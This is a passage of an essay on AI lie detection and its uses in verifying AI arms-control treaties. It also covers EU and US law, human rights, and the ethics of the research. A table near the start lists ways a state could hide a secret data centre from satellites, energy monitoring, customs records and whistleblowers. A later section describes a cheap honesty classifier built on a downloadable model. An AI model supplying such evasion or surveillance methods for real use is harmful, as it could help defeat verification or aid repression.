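Outsiders have counted chips badly so far, although counting them sounds more reliable than judging whether people are lying. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and more than the secret project in that branch of *Plan A* has.

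A treaty might miss fewer chips. Smugglers were hiding them from American officials, whereas under an agreement the Chinese government could declare them. But the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, so the United States would have trouble proving that China had declared them all.

Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each method of detection:

| Method | What it could reveal | How a country could evade it |
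|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground and release the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained use of electricity | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | Unusual shipments of chips | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites and what they are for | Tighten secrecy and employ few people |

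Interviews are useful mainly because they fail for different reasons than satellites do. A country could evade several detection methods at once. *Plan A* considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which would have its own electricity and plenty of water to carry away heat. Interviews with the builders could still expose it.

Suppose satellites and chip records each miss a hidden site 30% of the time, independently, so that both miss it 9% of the time. If inspectors can also question ten people who would all have to know about the site, the risk of missing it falls to 0.7%, but if only two of the ten would know, it falls only to about 8%.

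Finding the right ten people is difficult, though, because inspectors can't question the staff of a site they don't know exists. If they picked engineers at random from the whole industry and 2% of those engineers worked on the secret project, the detector would flag 26% of them, compared with 25% if none did. Inspectors would need more than 20,000 interviews to notice the difference reliably. Bohn's plan to question officials who couldn't do their jobs without knowing about the project makes more sense. For AI, these might include the people who allocate electricity or manage the supply of chips. Inspectors could also ask to interview well-known researchers who had suddenly stopped publishing.

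### Consent, protection and trust

No government has to let foreigners question its officials. The United States would probably have to accept the same tests it demanded of China, so researchers at American AI companies would have to answer questions from a machine that Beijing had approved. Some would refuse on principle. If refusing carried no penalty, anyone with something to hide could also refuse, but if inspectors treated a refusal as a failed test, they would accuse honest people who objected to the test.

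Employees may also be afraid of their own government. Before the invasion of Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview people in private and to take them and their families abroad. But several Iraqi scientists refused to speak without an Iraqi official in the room. They had seen what happened to Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected to Jordan in 1995. His defection led to the discovery of much of what Iraq had hidden. He returned the next year, and gunmen killed him within days.

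Lie detection adds a new danger for employees, who can fail the test even if they disclose nothing. An engineer who loyally denies that a secret site exists might still react in a way that the detector flags, and their government could then punish them for failing to hide the lie.

Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only how many people at a site the detector flagged, and keeping the names from everyone. But if they visited the site the next day, the government would know that someone had been flagged. Inspectors could avoid this by also visiting sites at random, so that a visit didn't prove that anyone had been flagged.

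Each government would also want to know who had built the detector. China might suspect that an American detector would flag innocent people to give the United States an excuse to search military sites, while Americans might suspect that a Chinese one would clear every Chinese official. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a country was complying, but both sides would have to trust the third party to be competent and impartial.

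A joint test would be a better starting point. Each country could recruit volunteers and tell a random half of them to lie about a harmless secret, such as the contents of a box. Engineers from both countries could measure how well the same detector worked on Americans and Chinese, and take apart randomly chosen machines to check for tampering. This would answer Orlansky's question about different cultures without exposing military secrets, although volunteers would have less to fear from being caught than real officials. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, which could include a test like this.

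### When inspectors learn too much

A lie detector could make an agreement harder to reach even if both sides trusted it. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to give the inspecting country a military advantage.

In their model, one country could secretly arm while another monitors it. In slightly simplified form, an agreement can deter secret cheating only if:

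(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect it if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates by saving both countries the cost of an arms race or a war. *G* is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, compared with getting caught, and *k* is the cost of building them. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

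With invented numbers (*λ* = 10%, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1), monitors need at least a 44% chance of detecting the cheating. If the new weapons are more valuable and *G* is 100, they need 89%. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be enough, but it has to be better when the weapon would change the balance of power more.

Too much monitoring can also undermine an agreement. If it reveals too many of the monitored country's weaknesses, the other country may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the monitored country can safely allow.

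Iraq shows how these limits can conflict. The obvious people to question about hidden weapons were members of Saddam's Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But the same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect the regime, not to hide weapons, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

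Britain had a similar worry between the world wars. It resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, and France might then have stopped believing that Britain could help defend the French against Germany.

Interviews could make this problem worse. A government can move secret documents out of a building before inspectors arrive, but it can't make an engineer forget what they know. Someone who knows about a hidden data centre may also know how the country protects its networks or where it keeps its missiles.

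However, interviews could replace some inspections that reveal even more. If ten honest denials convince the United States that a Chinese military base has no secret data centre, American inspectors don't need to walk through it. Whether interviews help or hurt therefore depends largely on how tightly both countries can control the questions.

### A detector limited to agreed questions

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Early American proposals would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, but both countries decided this was too dangerous, and the final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without learning the technical details of the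 permitted ones.

A lie detector could work similarly. The two governments would agree on a few yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you know of a data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips that isn't on this list?" A machine would ask only those questions, analyse the answers inside a sealed unit and erase the recordings. It would then report a single count, such as "three of ten flagged".

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article that builds on Coe and Vaynman's theory, explains that the inspected country needs proof that a device can't collect more than the agreed information, not just a promise that it won't. The article calls this "demonstrable control". With a similar aim, researchers are developing ways to confirm that two nuclear warheads are the same without revealing either one's design.

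It is harder to prove that a lie detector keeps no recordings. Its builders would have to let the inspected country study the hardware and software, and that country could then use what it learned to coach its staff. Keeping the scoring software secret would prevent this, but then China, for example, would have to trust that an American program was not secretly recording Chinese engineers' answers to analyse later.

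Fixed questions would also be easier to evade. A government could divide a project among several sites with 9,000 chips each, or falsely tell the staff that their data centre was on the official list. The staff would then answer honestly, and the detector would correctly pass them. Inspectors would need to revise the questions regularly, and each revision would need the agreement of a government that might be cheating.

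Inspectors would also be tempted to ask where a secret data centre is. If ten engineers knew about it, a concealed information test could help. The examiner would read them a list of provinces and record which one produced the strongest reactions. But the same method could locate missile bases, so the inspected country would have good reason to allow only questions about whether a secret data centre exists. Inspectors would then have to find it by other means.

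## Can rules allow the useful uses and prevent repression?

Two governments can hold each other to a short list of permitted questions because either can withdraw from the treaty. A person who faces a lie detector at work or in a police station relies on the law for protection. As of December 2026, the law in Europe and the United States protects job applicants fairly well, criminal suspects less well, and people questioned by security services hardly at all.

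### Police and borders in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk, which means they are legal if makers and users meet certain duties. The Act's *Annex III* lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when used by police or by border, visa and asylum officials, where other laws permit them. The Act therefore doesn't ban police from using lie detectors, but it doesn't give them legal authority to do so either.

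The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give "similar tools" a broad meaning that includes voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain scans, and software that interprets micro-expressions, body language or speech. A program that reads only transcripts might not count as a polygraph, but it would often be high-risk anyway, because the guidelines separately list software that helps police judge a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also lists software that rates the plausibility of an asylum seeker's story.

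Sellers could avoid the polygraph category by offering software that draws no conclusion about truthfulness. Under the draft guidelines, such software is not a polygraph if it transcribes a police interview and flags changes in pitch or pace, though it might count as emotion recognition. A program used at the border can avoid the duties for high-risk systems if it only highlights word-for-word differences between two statements. An officer who sees many differences may well conclude that the traveller is lying.

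The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and makers of police and border lie detectors can certify their own compliance. Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from these requirements, which is sensible given how badly reviewers perform.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Systems intended for public authorities may have until 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s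 Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

### Emotions, intentions and political opinions

The Act does ban AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and its enforcement rules since August 2026. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary, the ban covers recruitment but not software that infers emotions from written text.

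It isn't clear whether the ban covers lie detectors. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but the ban itself mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to leave out inferring intentions. The draft guidelines distinguish polygraphs, which infer deception, from systems that infer sadness or anger, although they also say that a lie detector may use fear as a sign of lying. An employer could therefore argue that its software detects lies, not feelings. Even if that argument succeeded, using the software on job applicants would still be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that evaluates candidates.

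Outside work and school, emotion recognition is high-risk but legal. The European Commission describes it as intrusive, of limited reliability and hard to generalise. When the Commission asked the public whether to change the list of bans, several respondents wanted to add emotion recognition in migration. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission saw no immediate need to do so, because there was no evidence that the high-risk rules were too weak. But those rules hadn't started to apply, so there could hardly have been any evidence either way.

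Another ban, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, is more relevant to repression. It forbids using biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion, religious belief or sexual orientation. This would seem to rule out the loyalty kiosk that a Chinese institute displayed in Hefei. It should also rule out a face-reading lie detector that checks the answer to "Do you support the government?", since the verdict reveals a political opinion. The ban has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's preamble gives harmless examples, such as sorting pictures by hair colour, but a government could try to read the exception more widely.

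### The exemption for national security

None of these rules applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* sets out. If police and an intelligence service share a lie detector, the maker must meet the high-risk duties, but the intelligence service is exempt from the duties of a user. If only the intelligence service uses it, and not for police work, the Act doesn't apply at all. A European version of the Pentagon's new polygraph would probably be exempt.

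*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a blog post from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, argues that this exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law, so a court might narrow it. The post also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An agency looking for violent extremists, for example, could describe its work as either.

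The Act also covers only systems that companies sell in the EU or whose results people use there. So a European company could apparently build a loyalty test that would be illegal in the EU and sell it to a foreign secret police force without breaking the Act.

### American law

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and any similar device used to give an opinion about someone's honesty. Employers investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee they reasonably suspect to take a polygraph test, but no other lie detector test. Even then, they can't fire someone just for failing or refusing the test. Security firms and drug companies have narrower exemptions.

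The law doesn't apply to federal, state or local government, so the FBI and the Pentagon could test their staff for leaks without breaking it, though it would usually prohibit a supermarket from doing the same.

AI makes it harder to decide what counts as a lie detector. Massachusetts has its own ban, which covers written examinations as well as devices. Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under this law after a video interview for a job. He alleged that AI had analysed his face and voice, partly to judge his integrity, and that CVS had not given him the notice about lie detectors that the state requires. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but did not finally decide whether the software was a lie detector. If such software does count, many companies that don't use polygraphs may still be using lie detectors.

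American courts have distrusted lie detectors for a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court excluded a lie detector test based on blood pressure because scientists did not generally accept it. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have also considered whether anyone has tested a method and how often it is wrong. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a complete ban on polygraph evidence in military trials. The defendant had passed a polygraph in which he denied using drugs, but his urine contained methamphetamine. Some states admit polygraph results if both sides agree beforehand, and New Mexico admits them more freely.

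Even if courts exclude the results of lie detection tests, police can still use the tests in interrogations. If a suspect fails the test and then confesses voluntarily, a jury can usually hear the confession. American police are also generally allowed to lie to adult suspects about the evidence, which could include the result of a test.

The Supreme Court has never settled whether the state may force a suspect to take a lie detector test. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), it allowed police to take a driver's blood without his consent, because blood is physical evidence and not testimony. But it remarked that lie detector tests may really be a way of getting testimony. Although not binding, that remark undermines Sam Harris's comparison between lie detection and a blood sample.

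### Freedom of thought

International law has a stronger rule on paper. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought even in a national emergency. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts or their adherence to a religion or belief. A compulsory test of political loyalty would clearly violate this rule. The covenant also protects anyone facing a criminal charge from having to testify against themselves or confess, though this doesn't obviously help an employee who risks only losing a job.

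China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Russia and Iran have ratified it and still imprison people for their opinions. The UN Human Rights Committee can criticise a government for breaking the covenant but can't force it to comply.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter the activity of the brain and nervous system. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and warns against using such devices to monitor workers. The recommendation isn't legally binding, and it focuses mainly on brain data, while the cheapest lie detectors need only a transcript.

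The table shows how the main AI and lie-detector laws would apply to five people.

| Person tested | EU AI Act | US Employee Polygraph Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant for a shop job | High-risk, and possibly banned | Banned |
| Criminal suspect | High-risk | Doesn't apply |
| Traveller at the border | High-risk | Doesn't apply |
| Intelligence officer suspected of leaking | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
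| Dissident held by a foreign dictatorship | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The people listed last have the most to lose, and they have little protection except human-rights law, which the dictatorship can ignore. Other laws might still help the first four.

### What each safeguard would stop

An outright ban works best against companies, because they have to advertise their products and can be sued. It would also stop police in countries where courts can overrule them. Oravec goes further than the law and argues that employers who have a choice should give up technological lie detection, even for legitimate purposes such as preventing theft. Little would be lost by giving it up for screening, since most of the people current detectors flag are honest. More would be lost by banning every use, because treaty inspectors could no longer use detectors when questioning volunteers.

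No ban can reliably stop someone from building a text classifier in private. Philosophy bear built one from Ministral-3-8B, a model anyone can download. At two bytes for each of its 8 billion parameters, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. The part that judges honesty is much smaller. It is a logistic regression with 4,096 weights and a constant, or about 16 kilobytes, so it would fit in an email. (It worked only on statements about liking or disliking someone, so copying it wouldn't give a secret police force a general lie detector.)

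#### Independent accuracy tests

Regulators could require makers to prove their claims on new people, with data that the makers have never seen. This would remove many bad products, because most published figures come from the developers or from datasets that give the answers away. The tests would need to be large. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* honest people, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about:

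3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence)

To show that its system wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest people as lying, a maker would have to test 300 honest people without a mistake. To show a rate below 0.1%, which screening a large workforce might require, it would have to test 3,000 without a mistake. The certificate would also have to specify the use it covers.

This rule would stop careless buyers and dishonest sellers, but not a ruler who wants a machine mainly to frighten people. If the results were public, a secret police force that wanted a detector that works could also use them to choose which one to copy.

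#### Consent and a right to refuse

A right to refuse protects people only if they don't suffer for refusing. The American rule against firing someone just for refusing a test is a good model, although an employer can still find another excuse. Consent means less at a border, where a traveller who refuses may miss a flight or arouse suspicion, and it means nothing in a police state.

Software also weakens consent because it can assess people without having them sit for a test. Oravec points out that AI systems can collect data remotely and without announcing it. An employer could run a classifier over years of old emails, and employees who didn't know about it couldn't refuse. A useful law would therefore have to cover judging someone's honesty from existing records, as well as tests that attach them to a machine.

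#### Export controls

The United States already requires a licence to export polygraphs and psychological stress analysis equipment to many countries, including China. EU exporters may need a licence for covert surveillance tools that a government could use for internal repression, but this rule probably doesn't cover a camera placed in front of a detainee.

These controls could slow down a small dictatorship that needs to buy a complete system, with training and repairs. They would do much less to China, which already makes its own cameras and loyalty kiosks. They also have little effect on free software, because American export rules generally don't cover software that is already public.

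#### Limits on sharing data and models

Keeping datasets private might do more to prevent repression than restricting models, because good models are already public, while statements verified to be lies are scarce. The shared collection of data that Loconte and colleagues propose would help science, but it would also help any government that wanted to build a general lie detector.

But a police state may not need shared data. It can compare what officials said publicly about their loyalty with what they wrote in intercepted messages, giving it labelled political lies that no university has. Limits on sharing data would therefore mostly stop small companies, weaker regimes and amateurs. They would also make it harder for independent researchers to discover that a detector had learned to recognise websites or writing styles rather than lies. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent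 laboratory hold the data, test other people's detectors on it and publish the error rates.

#### Detectors limited to agreed questions

American law already limits what private employers can ask in a polygraph test. When a test is allowed, the examiner must let the employee review the questions beforehand and can't ask about religion, politics, race, sexual behaviour or union membership. CIA examiners asked staff about homosexuality, which this rule would have forbidden if it had applied to the agency.

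A rule limiting which questions may be asked directly separates useful questions from repressive ones. Under such a rule, an employer can ask about missing money but not about how someone votes. But the rule works only if somebody other than the examiner can enforce it. Two treaty partners can seal a machine and inspect it together, and a court can throw out answers to a forbidden question. A dictator who owns the machine can change the questions. The rule also doesn't prevent anyone from using a text classifier to analyze old messages, because that involves no questions.

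### Should anyone do the research?

Since rules can't reach the most dangerous users, some people would rather scientists did not develop lie detectors. They argue that a lie detector differs from most technologies that people can misuse. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, define misuse as using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable. A detector that exposes a dissident is doing what its inventors designed it to do, so they can't make it safe by removing a dangerous feature. They also can't choose who uses a method once they publish it.

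The usual reply is that authoritarian states will build accurate lie detectors anyway. If democracies don't build them, dictators may be the only ones who have them, and nobody else will know how well they work or how to defeat them. Democracies would also miss the benefits, such as evidence that a rival has no secret weapons programme.

This reply is partly right, since the cameras in Xinjiang and the kiosk in Hefei show that Chinese institutions want such tools. But they may not be able to build good ones. A secret police force has trouble finding out whether its own detector works, because its officers may be afraid to report failures. Open research by foreign universities would solve that problem for it. Even if a regime would eventually succeed without that help, a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to the people it would otherwise have caught.

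It also isn't clear how democracies would "shape" a detector that a dictatorship controls. A Western laboratory can build in consent, fixed questions and automatic deletion, but a foreign government can copy the classifier and leave out these safeguards. The argument for shaping the technology is much stronger when several parties have to agree on the design, as in arms control.

Whether research is justified therefore depends on what kind it is. Testing lie-detection products that police already use helps innocent suspects and gives courts a reason to exclude bad evidence. Studying how people can use chatbots to defeat classifiers helps dissidents, although it also helps spies and fraudsters. Collecting thousands of verified lies about political beliefs and training the strongest available model on them would mostly help people who want to know what others believe. Researchers could reasonably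 refuse to do this and still do the other two kinds of research.

Philosophy bear's experiment doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. The warning it gave may help policymakers prepare, but the experiment also gave readers a cheap method to copy. Reporting the accuracy without the details would have kept most of the warning and made the method harder to copy, but it would also have made the result harder for others to check.

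One laboratory's refusal won't achieve much if others carry on. Boulanin and colleagues call managing AI's risks a collective action problem and conclude that self-governance by researchers and companies won't be enough without coordination between governments. Small and medium-sized companies told Boulanin's team that preventing harmful uses of their products was rarely a top priority. That is a bad sign for lie detection, because small companies such as Converus and CyberQ sell it directly to police, employers and investigators.
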